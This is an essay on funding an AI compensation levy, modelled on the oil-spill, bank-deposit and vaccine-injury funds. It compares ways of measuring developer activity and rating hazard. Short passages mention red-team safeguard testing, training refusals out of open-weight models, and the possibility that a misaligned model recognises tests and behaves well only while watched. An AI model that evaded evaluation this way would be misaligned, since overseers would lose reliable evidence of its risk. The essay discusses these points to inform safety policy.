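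In *Holding AI Accountable*, Lior (2024) thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their algorithms resemble each other, and some harms may show only years later, as they did with DES. Concentration helps, since a plaintiff can sue four or five developers far more easily than 200 drug makers. The resemblance between models is weaker support. Like the four models in the hospital attack, AI models are often fungible in the two senses that make the culprit hard to find, but they are not fungible in the sense that would make sales a fair measure of risk. Two models built on similar principles can respond quite differently when someone asks for help with an attack, depending on how their developers trained and monitored them. The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would take such differences into account by judging whether a model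 is defective partly on its developer's control mechanisms, security protocols and testing before release.

Choosing another unit can sometimes make products comparable. DES pills came in different strengths, so the danger was equal per milligram rather than per pill. Gasoline contained between 2% and 15% MTBE, an additive, but a court still allowed a market-share claim for polluted groundwater because it could count the additive instead of the gasoline. Rostron notes that other judges refused to do the same for benzene in gasoline and for lead in paint. No unit of AI activity is likely to be as uniform as a milligram of DES. But suppose developers' hazard rates differ by a factor of 50 per user and only by a factor of three per action that their models take. If the levy were charged per action, the risk rating would have much smaller differences to correct for, and a mistake in the rating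 would do less damage.

### How the international oil fund counts tonnes

Oil importers have paid a levy on their activity for decades, though most have never spilled anything. The present system is based on the IMO's *International Convention on the Establishment of an International Fund for Compensation* (1992), which took effect in 1996. It created the 1992 Fund, which pays victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's payment is not enough.

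The shipowner pays first. Under the liability treaty, victims can claim only against the tanker's registered owner, who must carry insurance if the ship has more than 2,000 tonnes of persistent oil on board (IOPC Funds, 2025). The owner's liability is limited according to the ship's size. According to Steamship Mutual, a mutual insurer for shipowners, the limit is 4.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for every further ton, up to 89.77 million SDR. (An SDR is a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund defines from several currencies. The maximum was worth about $115 million in 2001.) The owner of a 50,000-ton tanker is therefore liable for up to 32.9 million SDR. The 1992 Fund then pays further compensation, up to a combined total of 203 million SDR, and a Supplementary Fund raises that ceiling to 750 million SDR in countries that have joined it.

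Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea in a year pay for the 1992 Fund. Under the British *Merchant Shipping Act 1995*, the importer pays if the oil comes from abroad, and otherwise the company that receives it pays. Companies report their tonnage to their own government. Grenada's *Oil Pollution Damage Compensation Fund International Convention Act* (2021), for example, requires a report by 1 March of the following year, and the government passes the figures on to the Fund.

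Each autumn the Fund's member states decide how much money it needs and divide that sum by the tonnes received. This is a fixed-total levy. The notices of IOPC Funds (2019), IOPC Funds (2021), IOPC Funds (2023) and IOPC Funds (2025) give these figures:

| Levy | Oil received in | Sum to raise | Million tonnes | Pence per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agia Zoni II* spill | 2016 | £5.0 million | 1,546 | 0.32 |
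| General Fund | 2020 | £12.2 million | 1,359 | 0.90 |
| General Fund | 2021 | £5.5 million | 1,389 | 0.40 |
| General Fund | 2024 | £8.0 million | 1,445 | 0.55 |

The tonnage hardly changed between 2020 and 2021, but the rate fell by more than half because the Fund needed less. At the latest rate, a company just above the threshold pays about £830 and one that received 50 million tonnes pays about £277,000. The threshold saves the Fund from collecting many tiny debts, and the Fund loses very little revenue as a result. It also gives companies a reason to split into smaller ones, so the treaty adds together the tonnage received by companies under common control, and an AI levy would need the same rule.

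The General Fund pays for administration and for the smaller part of each claim. When a spill costs more than the General Fund covers, the member states set up a separate Major Claims Fund for it and charge companies according to the oil they received in the year before the spill. The tanker *Agia Zoni II* sank off Greece in 2017, so the 2019 levy for it used 2016 tonnage. A company therefore cannot reduce its levy by receiving less oil after the spill. Contributors get back any leftover money in proportion to what they paid. The fund for the *Hebei Spirit* spill returned £7.3 million this way.

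For AI, the four quarters before the incident would be a better base for the levy than the year used for oil. Oil imports change slowly, but a developer's activity could grow tenfold in a year, and a levy that copied the oil rule exactly would then be based on out-of-date figures.

Charging oil importers has practical advantages. A tanker may be the only asset of a foreign shell company, whereas an importer has storage tanks on shore and intends to stay in business. Tonnage is also hard to hide, because the seller, the port and the customs office each record the delivery. Even so, the Fund's totals include estimates for companies that did not report. The levy's weakness is that an importer that hires well-kept ships pays the same rate per tonne as one that hires the cheapest. Critics have argued that this weakens the incentive to take care.

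### The American tax and the HNS accounts

The United States funds its own Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund with a per-barrel tax. Refineries pay it on the crude oil they receive, and importers pay it on petroleum products. Congress set the rate at nine cents from 2017 and scheduled the tax to end on 31 December 2025 unless extended. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006 and again in 2019.

The American oil levy has a fixed rate of nine cents a barrel, so a billion barrels bring in $90 million whether the fund needs $10 million or $500 million. That rate comes to about 66 US cents a tonne, roughly ninety times the international fund's latest General Fund levy, partly because the American fund builds up a reserve while the international one mostly collects what it expects to spend. Payers know the American rate in advance, but if the tax lapses, the fund can go years without new tax revenue.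 The law behind an AI levy should therefore have no expiry date.

A third system, the Hazardous and Noxious Substances (HNS) Convention, comes closest to what AI needs. Governments agreed it in 1996 and revised it in 2010, and it would cover accidents at sea involving chemicals, gases and other dangerous cargoes. A tonne of liquefied gas and a tonne of acid are dangerous in different ways, so the convention counts them separately. It has separate accounts for oil, liquefied natural gas and liquefied petroleum gas, and a general account with sectors for the remaining cargoes. Importers of one cargo pay only for accidents with that cargo. If too little of a cargo is subject to the levy, its separate account does not open and the cargo goes into the general account, because one accident could otherwise ruin a handful of importers.

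The convention was still not in force at the end of 2025, so nobody knows how well the accounts work in practice. The delay is partly because governments must report the tonnage of a long list of substances before the fund can start, which is far more laborious than reporting crude oil.

### Revenue and users

An AI developer's revenue is the easiest thing to verify, because auditors and tax offices already check it, but it is a poor measure of risk. A developer that lets 500 million people use a model free of charge earns little from them, but they can still get bad medical advice. A developer that halves its prices halves its levy, even if its customers use the model exactly as before.

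Companies can also influence how much AI revenue they report. Suppose a software company sells an office package to 100 million subscribers at $300 a year and then builds a model into it. It reports $3 billion in AI revenue if it attributes 10% of the price to AI, and $9 billion if it attributes 30%. Neither figure is false, since the model has no price of its own. A group with subsidiaries in several countries has even more control over what it reports, because it sets the prices they charge each other for access to the model.

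Counting sales also leaves out harm that occurs without a sale. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law suits frontier AI models best because it can cover harm that arises in several ways. The article's abstract in The ALI Adviser mentions models that a developer uses internally, poor security for model weights, and the open release of a model. A developer with no customers could still create a large expected loss in each of these ways.

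The number of users does include people who pay nothing, and it would be a reasonable basis for harms to the users themselves, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot. It is a poor measure of risk for most other harms. The criminals who attacked the hospitals might have had a single account, and one business customer may pass a model on to a million people whom the developer never sees. The number is also hard for outsiders to check. Someone who opens five accounts may count once or five times, and the developer decides how often a person must return to be an "active" user. A levy on users would reward developers for choosing a strict definition.

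### Tokens and agent running time

Developers count tokens because they charge business customers for them. Their servers record the number automatically, and an auditor could compare it with the bills from the company that runs the data center. The servers record free and internal use in the same way as paid use, so a token count can include all three.

Token counts are hard to compare because each developer defines its own tokens. If one model divides a page into 500 tokens and another divides it into 650, the second developer seems 30% more active although both models have read the same page. A levy on tokens would also reward developers for using bigger tokens. The fund can avoid this by counting characters of text, and by fixing similar units for sound and images. It would still have to decide whether to count the working notes that many models write before they answer. A model that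 checks its answer for errors writes longer notes, so charging for them would make checking more expensive. The fund should probably count only the text that enters and leaves the system.

A second problem is that danger depends on what the text is about, and no way of counting text can account for that. A 500-character description of a flaw in a hospital's software may be more dangerous than a million characters of homework help. Rating different kinds of use by risk can correct part of this problem.

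Agents, the systems that carry out tasks by using other software, do harm mainly through their actions, such as deleting files, sending messages or spending money. Running time, meaning the number of agents multiplied by the hours they work, seems a natural measure, much as insurers of machinery might ask how long a machine runs, but it would favour developers of faster agents. An agent that works twice as fast can do the same damage in half the time, so its developer would pay half as much for it.

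Counting the actions an agent takes outside the model, such as changing a file or sending a payment, is better because each one requires a call to another program, which leaves a record. Developers could still lower their count by letting an agent write one script that changes 10,000 files at once, so the fund would need to sample the records to see what typical actions do. A developer has the full record if the agent runs on its servers, but if a customer runs the controlling software on its own machines, the developer sees requests and may not know which of them led to actions. The developer could then report an estimate based on similar customers, as long as an auditor can check the method.

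### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model. It is already a legal criterion for which models need closer supervision. It correlates with what a model can do, the developer knows it early, and an outsider can check it against the number of chips, the hours they ran and the electricity they used. A levy on training compute would also cover models that no customer has used.

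Developers can count compute in ways that make a model look smaller. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. Part of the model's ability came from distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another, and the $6 million left out the cost of training the stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for closing such gaps:

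1. Count everything the project used, including teacher models, data preparation, failed runs and versions that the developer threw away.
2. Leave out models and data that others had already made freely available.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing whether a model helps criminals.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures do not exist.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
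6. Set separate thresholds for compute and for cost, because a developer can trade one for the other.
7. Update the rules regularly.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended narrower rules under which developers would count only the complete training run and leave out discarded branches. Casper and colleagues object that this would let developers move much of their work into activities that are not counted.

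These principles were meant for thresholds, and a levy gives more developers a reason to hide compute. Hiding a tenth of its compute helps a developer avoid a threshold of 10²⁶ operations only if it is slightly above the line, but under a levy it saves any developer a tenth of its bill every year. If the levy raises a fixed total, competitors at least have a reason to object, because they have to pay what the developer avoids. The fund could publish each developer's reported totals and let rivals challenge them.

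The exemption for safety work matters even more here than under a threshold. Suppose the levy is $1 million for every 10²⁵ operations, and a developer spends 2 × 10²⁵ operations testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Without the exemption, it would pay an extra $2 million for running that test. But the exemption would give developers a reason to label as much of their work as possible as safety work. They could claim it for training a model to follow instructions more reliably, which may prevent accidents but also makes the model more useful. Casper and colleagues would exempt only work that does not improve the model's abilities, and would require the developer to justify each exemption in its report. These conditions are strict, but probably necessary when the label reduces what a developer pays.

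Casper and colleagues leave free models out of a project's compute count, partly because nobody can trace how much compute went into them and partly because everyone has access to them. They would still count a developer's own recent releases, say those from the six months before the project began, so that the developer cannot reset its count by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it. Under a levy that followed this rule, a company that builds on someone else's free model would pay only for the training it adds. This seems fair as long as the company that released the model has paid for the rest.

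Compute has two weaknesses that no accounting standard can fix. First, it doesn't reflect how much people use a model, so a developer owes the same levy for a model with a thousand users as for one with a billion if both took the same compute to train. Second, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If they all improve at the same rate, their shares of a fixed-total levy don't change. But if two developers split the levy equally and one learns to train an equally dangerous model with half the compute, its share falls from 50% to 33%.

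Risk need not grow in proportion to compute. Ten small models may together use as much compute as one large model, yet be unable to plan an attack that the large one could. The first developer to train a model with a dangerous ability probably adds more risk than the fifth. A levy based on total compute misses both effects, so the fund should at least exempt models below a minimum size.

### A separate measure for each type of harm

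None of these measures works for every harm, so the fund should follow the HNS Convention and keep several accounts, each with its own measure:

| Type of harm | What to count | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday harm from a model's answers, such as a wrong dose or a false accusation | text, sound and images served, including free use | data center bills |
| Damage done by agents | actions outside the model, including the developer's own use | samples of the agents' records |
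| Catastrophes, including those that follow from theft or misuse | compute used to train large models, whether released or not | chips, electricity and itemized reports |

Compute suits the catastrophe account because a disaster may need only one copy of a capable model and very little use of it, so the danger hardly depends on how many questions the model answers. Harm from everyday mistakes, however, grows with use, since a model that gives a wrong dose once in ten million answers will give more wrong doses as it answers more questions.

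Anyone can copy an open-weight model and run it on a private computer, so the developer cannot measure how much people use it after release. Download figures help little because one download may lead to thousands of copies or to none. The fund should charge the developer once, at release, for the harm it expects the model to cause over its useful life. Compute is the only one of these measures that the developer knows at that point. Such a charge could be too much for a university, which is another reason to exempt small models.

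The choice of measure changes the bills considerably. Suppose the fund expects to pay $60 million for everyday harm, $20 million for damage by agents and $120 million for catastrophes. Developer A runs a popular chatbot and has 90% of the text served, half of the agents' actions and 40% of the training compute. Developer B has the rest. Before any adjustment for how dangerous each developer's activity is, the bills are:

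A: 0.9 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.4 × 120 = $112 million

B: 0.1 × 60 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.6 × 120 = $88 million

If the fund based the levy only on text, A would pay $180 million and B $20 million. If it used only compute, A would pay $80 million and B $120 million. Each developer would no doubt argue for the measure that charges it less.

Separate accounts lead to disputes over which one should pay. If a fault in an AI agent shuts down one hospital, the claim belongs to the agent account, but if the same fault shuts down 200 hospitals, it has caused a catastrophe. The simplest solution is to divide claims by size, as the oil fund does when it moves the larger part of an expensive spill into a Major Claims Fund. The agent account could pay the first $500 million of any incident and the catastrophe account the rest. Setting the threshold in advance matters more than the exact figure, because after an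 incident every developer will know which account would cost it less.

A small charge on revenue could still pay for the fund's offices and staff, since it is cheap to collect and roughly follows what each developer can afford. These costs arise even in a year without claims and do not depend on any developer's risk.

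## Rating in advance how dangerous each developer's activity is

Once the fund has counted a developer's activity, it multiplies that figure by a hazard rate. Motor insurers can work out how dangerous each type of vehicle is from a long record of crashes. Nobody has such a record for AI disasters, so the fund has to judge the danger from what it can observe before anything goes wrong.

A levy that doesn't depend on how dangerous each developer's activity is gives developers little reason to be careful. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, gives the example of the fees that American nuclear operators paid for government indemnity. The government calculated each fee by multiplying the plant's maximum power output by a fixed number, so an operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running the plant more safely. Bank regulators, by contrast, charge a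 bank more if it seems more likely to fail.

### The American scorecard for large banks

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) runs the American deposit guarantee and charges the banks for it every quarter. As in a × h, it multiplies an amount by a rate. The amount is the bank's average total assets minus its average tangible equity, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *FDIC Proposes Revisions to Insured Depository Institution Resolution Planning Rule* (2026). For a bank with at least $10 billion in assets, the FDIC finds the rate in four steps:

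1. It converts each piece of evidence into a score. Supervisors rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (close to failure). In the Code of Federal Regulations' *12 C.F.R. § 327 app B to Subpart A of Part 327*, an average rating C of up to 3.5 becomes a score of 25 + (20/3) × (C² − 1), so a rating of 1 scores 25, a 2 scores 45 and a 3 scores 78. Most financial ratios score between 0 and 100, in a straight line between two cutoffs.
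2. It combines these scores into a performance score. The supervisors' rating counts for 30%, the bank's ability to survive losses on its assets for 50%, and its ability to survive a loss of funding for 20%.
3. It multiplies the performance score by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, which depends on how much the FDIC would lose if the bank failed.
4. It converts the total score into a rate in basis points, or hundredths of a percent.

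Under the schedule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023), the initial rate runs from 5 to 32 basis points as long as the FDIC's reserve is below 2% of insured deposits, as it still was in early 2026. For scores between 30 and 90, the rate is

5 + 27 × [1.4245 × (score/100)³ − 0.0385]

Suppose a bank scores 45 for its supervisors' rating, 60 for assets and 50 for funding. Its performance score is 0.3 × 45 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 53.5. If its failure would be fairly expensive, the factor might be 1.1, which gives a total score of 58.9 and a rate of 11.8 basis points. On a base of $100 billion, the bank pays $118 million a year. It would pay $50 million with the best score and $320 million with the worst, before some further adjustments. Because the formula cubes the score, a rise from 80 to 90 adds 8.3 basis points to the rate, compared with 2.3 for a rise from 40 to 50.

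The performance score stands for the probability of a failure and the loss severity factor for its cost, so the scorecard roughly follows the definition of r as probability times loss. An AI fund could also score the two separately. Testing models for longer makes a disaster less likely, while being able to shut down a misbehaving agent within a minute reduces the loss if one happens.

The FDIC's *Assessment Rate Adjustment Guidelines for Large and Highly Complex Institutions* (2011) let officials change a bank's total score to reflect risks that the scorecard formula misses, and banks can ask them to. The FDIC's *Large and Highly Complex Bank Requests for Adjustments to Total Score* lists requests from 2018 to 2025. In one, a bank argued that the scorecard treated its interest-only mortgages as high-risk even though the borrowers were wealthy and had good credit. An AI developer could make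 a similar argument about a model that scores high on a hacking test but is available only to security companies.

In June 2026 the FDIC proposed a discount that would suit an AI fund well. The *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Assessments Thresholds, Rate Schedules, and Adjustments* (2026) would lower a large bank's rate by half a basis point if the bank passed a test of whether it could give potential buyers, within 48 hours, the documents they would need if it failed. There would be no partial credit. A bank would save another half a basis point by giving the FDIC temporary access to its data systems. On a base of $100 billion, each discount is worth $5 million a year. Officials only have to check whether the bank can do something that would reduce the loss, without estimating how likely it is to fail. An AI fund could likewise give a discount to a developer that stops all its agents within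 a set time in an unannounced drill.

The FDIC rates small banks using seven financial ratios and supervisors' ratings, which it says predict failure over the next three years. It could check this because roughly 500 American banks failed in the years after the 2008 crisis. Large banks fail much less often, and a scorecard for frontier AI developers can't yet be checked this way, because none of them has caused a catastrophe.

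### The European multiplier and a bill that nobody could check

The EU's Single Resolution Fund pays for winding down failing banks in the countries of the banking union. It had to collect at least 1% of the deposits that guarantee schemes cover there, so it used a fixed-total levy. A bank's base is its liabilities, minus its own funds and the covered deposits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2015) excludes some further items, such as certain debts between companies in the same group, and adjusts the base for risk under four headings:

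| Heading | Weight | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Risk exposure | 50% | capital, leverage |
| Funding | 20% | stable funding, liquid assets |
| Importance to the financial system | 10% | loans and deposits between banks |
| Further indicators | 20% | trading, complexity, past public rescue |

The authority combines the indicators into a multiplier between 0.8 and 1.5. The riskiest bank therefore pays about 1.9 times as much as the safest bank with the same base, while the American rates differ by a factor of 6.4 even before adjustments. The smallest banks skip the calculation and pay a lump sum of €1,000 to €50,000, unless the authority finds one unusually risky for its size. That exception would be useful in an AI fund too, since a small laboratory can own a dangerous model.

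If B is a bank's base and q its multiplier, its contribution is

F × Bᵢqᵢ / (B₁q₁ + B₂q₂ + …)

Suppose three banks with equal bases have to raise €100 million, and their multipliers are 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. They pay €22.9 million, €34.3 million and €42.9 million. If the middle bank lowers its multiplier to 0.9, its bill falls to €28.1 million, but the other two banks' bills rise to €25.0 million and €46.9 million, although they have changed nothing. Neither of those two can confirm its new bill without knowing about the change in the middle bank's multiplier.

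Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public bank, sued over this problem. The Single Resolution Board, which runs the fund, had ranked the banks on each indicator and sorted them into groups, so the German bank's charge for 2017 depended on confidential figures from thousands of competitors. In 2020 the EU's General Court annulled the charge. It also found the method partly unlawful because banks could not check the result without seeing the data. In July 2021 the Court of Justice disagreed about the method, holding that the Board could keep business secrets but had to disclose as much as it could without revealing them, such as the limits of each group. The Board had not done this, so the bank still won. The court left the charge in place for up to six months while the Board prepared a properly explained decision.

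That compromise works for banking because a figure for a group of several hundred banks reveals little about any one of them. With five frontier developers, a group might contain a single company. An AI fund should therefore publish fixed standards in advance and rate each developer against them, instead of ranking developers against each other. Under a fixed-rate levy, a developer could calculate its bill from its own data alone. Under a fixed-total levy, it would also need the sum in the formula's denominator, which an independent auditor could certify.

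In February 2026, the European Commission adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/63* (2026), which deleted one of the risk exposure indicators for banks. The indicator compared a bank's capital and certain debts with a legal minimum, but the law on that minimum had changed so much that banks could no longer supply uniform figures. Although the indicator's nominal weight was an eighth of the total, the Commission removed it instead of repairing it, noting that it changed contributions by only about 1% to 3% on average. Regulators have measured banks for decades, yet this indicator became useless within about ten years, so a fund should expect to replace its AI tests far more often.

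### Why a vaccine tax became flat

The United States also has a compensation fund whose rates were originally based on risk but no longer are. The National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program pays people injured by certain vaccines, without requiring proof that the manufacturer was at fault. Manufacturers fund it through a tax on each dose. From 1988 the tax was $4.56 for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus (DPT), $4.44 for measles, mumps and rubella, 29 cents for polio, and 6 cents for diphtheria and tetanus alone. The differences reflected what officials expected each vaccine to cost the fund.

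In 1997 Congress replaced these rates with 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. The charge on the DPT vaccine fell by about half, to $2.25, while the charge on the diphtheria and tetanus vaccine rose to $1.50, 25 times what it had been. The vaccines still differed in danger, but Congress seems to have had practical reasons for the change. The same law added three vaccines to the program, against hepatitis B, chickenpox and a form of meningitis, and a flat rate could apply to them at once, without an estimate of how many claims they would cause. The fund also had more money than it was paying out, so a slightly wrong rate did not harm victims.

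The old tax rates also didn't keep up with changes in the vaccines. In the 1990s manufacturers introduced a whooping cough vaccine that caused fewer reactions, but the law taxed every vaccine with a whooping cough component at the same $4.56. A manufacturer that switched to the safer version got no tax reduction. AI developers release new models every few months, so a rate written into a statute would go out of date much faster. The legislature should set the method and leave the ratings to an agency that can change them for each model.

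### Evidence about frontier models

No single test measures a developer's hazard rate, because a disaster usually requires several things to go wrong. The fund could look at five kinds of evidence.

Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model can do harmful things, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding someone through the production of a pathogen. They set an upper limit on the danger if the testers try hard enough to bring out what the model can do. Safeguard tests measure whether people can get the model to do those things despite its safeguards. Testers pose as criminals and try to talk the model out of refusing or to get past the software that monitors it.

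Security matters because thieves who copy a model's weights can run it without any safeguards. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that nuclear operators remain liable when outsiders cause harm that adequate security would have prevented. A levy can apply that principle in advance by charging more for a capable model with weak security. The danger also depends on who can use the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their own software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Selling access to the general public would have made the same model more dangerous.

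The last kind of evidence is the outside audit, which is needed to trust the other four. Kierans and colleagues describe developers' safety practices as so opaque that outsiders can hardly verify what the companies report about themselves. Illinois's SB 315, enacted in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Those audits start in 2028, so a fund that opened earlier would need to arrange its own. An audit that only confirms that a developer followed its own safety plan is also of limited use for a rating, because one developer may have promised much less than another.

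A fund that averaged these results, as the European system averages its indicators, would badly misjudge the risk from some developers. Suppose a model could help someone cause $10 billion of damage. Each year there is a 0.2% chance that a criminal gets past the safeguards and causes this damage, and a 0.3% chance that someone steals the model and does so. The expected annual loss is $20 million plus $30 million, or $50 million. Perfect safeguards would reduce it by 40%, to $30 million, but a scorecard that weighted safeguards and security equally could halve the developer's rating. If the chance of theft were 0.9%, perfect safeguards would reduce the expected loss by less than a fifth. The fund should estimate the expected loss from each route to a disaster separately and add up the results.

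Scorecards can also encourage bad habits. Kierans and colleagues cite research on Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima accident, which found that companies followed formal procedures while ignoring "uncomfortable knowledge". A rating that rewards a developer for having a long safety manual would encourage the same behaviour. Where possible, the fund should base its ratings on what happened when someone attacked the system rather than on the developer's written procedures.

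### How much safer a lower test score makes a model

The Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. To limit misuse, it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

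How much that result should reduce a developer's levy depends on how attackers use the model. If the damage grows in proportion to the number of tasks the model can do, the hazard rate falls by about 10%. But suppose an attack needs five successful steps in a row, and the model succeeds at each as often as it does on the test. The chance of completing the attack then falls from 0.905⁵, or 61%, to 0.81⁵, or 35%, a reduction of more than 40%. If the attackers can retry each step as often as they like, the reduction is close to zero. The same test result could therefore lead to a discount of anything from almost nothing to $43 million on a levy of $100 million.

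The comparison with the older model matters more for the rating. Moonshot made the new model less dangerous than it could have been, but it is still much better at hacking than its predecessor. A discount for removing the material is reasonable only if the levy also rises to reflect the increase from 33% to 81%. Otherwise a developer could release a far more dangerous model and pay less than before.

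Moonshot published the model's weights on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). For such a model, removing dangerous material from the training data protects better than teaching the model to refuse, because users can often train refusals away easily. They can also train the missing knowledge back in, though this takes more skill and the right data. The fund should therefore test an open-weight model after experts have spent a fixed budget trying to restore what the developer removed. If $50,000 of extra training brings the score back to 90%, the developer should get very little of the discount.

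### When outsiders cannot rule out a danger

Misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, is harder to evaluate because a misaligned model might recognise a test and behave well during it. Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but it called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

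A rater who used only the best guess would charge Anthropic too little. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that the yearly chance of a disaster is 0.01%, and 10% likely that it is 1%. The expected chance is

0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.109%

which is almost eleven times the best guess. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the reassuring evidence is wrong. If Anthropic could rule that possibility out, its expected loss would fall by about 90% without any change to its models. A levy that counts uncertainty in this way gives developers a strong reason to let outsiders in.

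In its review, METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A rating based on that reasoning should expire when the developer trains a more capable model. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, and these made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than it had from the public evidence. The fund's raters would need the same access, because raters who relied on the published report would have missed this.

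### Trout's survey of experts and developers

A government could survey experts and developers about the risks instead of building a scorecard. Trout proposes a compulsory indemnity programme in which the government covers disasters too large for private insurers and charges developers a fee for every large training run. The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of operations multiplied by a factor for how efficiently the developer uses them. A government agency would estimate how much various disasters would cost, and their probabilities would come from a regular survey of independent experts and the developers themselves. If the survey gave a run of a certain size a 0.2% chance of leading to a $50 billion disaster, the fee for that disaster would be $100 million.

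Developers know more about their models than any agency does, but they want a low fee. Trout would therefore pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer it. The rule rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. With equal weight on the two parts, a person who gives answer k scores

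ln(xₖ / yₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(zⱼ / xⱼ)

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k, yₖ is the geometric mean of the shares respondents predicted for that answer, and zⱼ is this person's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose ten experts say whether the chance of a particular disaster is above 1%. Four say yes and six say no. Everyone had predicted that 25% would say yes.

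| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | 25% | ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.42 |
| No | 60% | 75% | ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.28 |

The experts who said yes earn more, although they are the minority, because more experts said yes than anyone predicted. Everyone loses 0.05 for predicting the split inaccurately, and someone who had predicted a 40–60 split would have lost nothing.

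The rule encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who has seen alarming test results will suspect that some colleagues have seen similar ones, and that people who haven't will underestimate how many. That expert will therefore think "yes" is the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. So honest answers maximise a person's expected payment only if that person believes enough others will be honest and has no other interest in the result.

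Developers do have another interest, since they would all benefit from low answers. Suppose six more people join the survey and all say no whatever they believe, while the predictions stay the same. Then 4 out of 16 people say yes, which matches the predicted 25%, so the first part of the score is zero for both answers and honest respondents earn nothing extra. Trout would make sure that the vast majority of respondents are independent, fine those who collude and pay whistleblowers. These measures would help against an explicit agreement, but developers could all give low answers without one.

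Trout offers two further remedies. The government could make the survey payments large enough to outweigh the savings from a lower fee, which would be expensive if the fee is $100 million. Or it could ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's own fee. Trout notes that each developer could then raise its rivals' fees by reporting high risks, so an agreement to report low ones would be hard to maintain. But this replaces a reason to understate risk with a reason to exaggerate it. The two incentives may partly cancel out, but there is no guarantee they will do so exactly.

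The survey also has to measure how developers differ. Trout's sample question is how likely a disaster is for an AI trained with a given amount of compute. If the fee depends only on the answer, two developers with equally large training runs pay the same, even if one has far better security. Trout criticizes the nuclear fees for a similar fault, because they depended on a plant's maximum output. Asking about each developer separately would solve this, but most independent experts know little about any company's internal security, and the people who know a lot about it tend to work for that company.

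There may be no outcome to check experts' answers about AI disasters against for decades, and the Bayesian Truth Serum rewards answers that are more common than people expected, whether or not they are correct. If most experts share a mistaken idea that few of them expect the others to share, the method rewards them for it. Published surveys could also undermine the method, which fails if people predict the answers from a recent poll instead of their own knowledge. Trout would therefore ban participants from polling experts shortly before the official survey. But academics already publish large surveys on AI risk, and the ban wouldn't cover academics who do not take part.

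The fund could test the experts on questions whose answers will soon be known. For example, it might ask them each year whether any model will pass a particular hacking test within twelve months, and give more weight to those who have been right before. Experts who forecast these results well may still misjudge the chance of a one-in-a-thousand disaster, but a poor record is a reason to discount an expert's estimate.

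### Making insurers estimate the damage

Survey estimates of how likely each disaster is must be combined with estimates of what it would cost. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, August 2026) proposed getting these cost estimates from insurers, as the United States does for terrorism. Each year the Treasury publishes a scenario, and insurers have to estimate what it would cost them and the government. The 2026 scenario combines a hijacked cargo plane that explodes over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. The instructions give the coordinates of the crash and how long the cloud service is down. Estimated losses for an earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, exceeded $240 billion.

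The exercise is cheap, at $4 million to $7 million a year for the whole terrorism insurance programme. Insurers with less than $10 million in relevant premiums are exempt, and at least 90% of the others respond. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the exercise would work for AI because insurers already know how to estimate the cost of many of the consequences. An attack that disables a hospital's computers costs the hospital about as much whether a person or an AI agent planned it.

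Such an exercise would provide only L, the cost of each harm. Insurers in the terrorism programme don't estimate how likely the scenario is, so they couldn't tell the fund whether to charge for it at a probability of 1% or 0.001%. They also wouldn't say which developer's model was involved. Carpenter and colleagues expect underwriting discipline to reduce the emphasis on the least plausible catastrophes, but this seems doubtful if insurers only estimate the damage after someone else has chosen the scenario.

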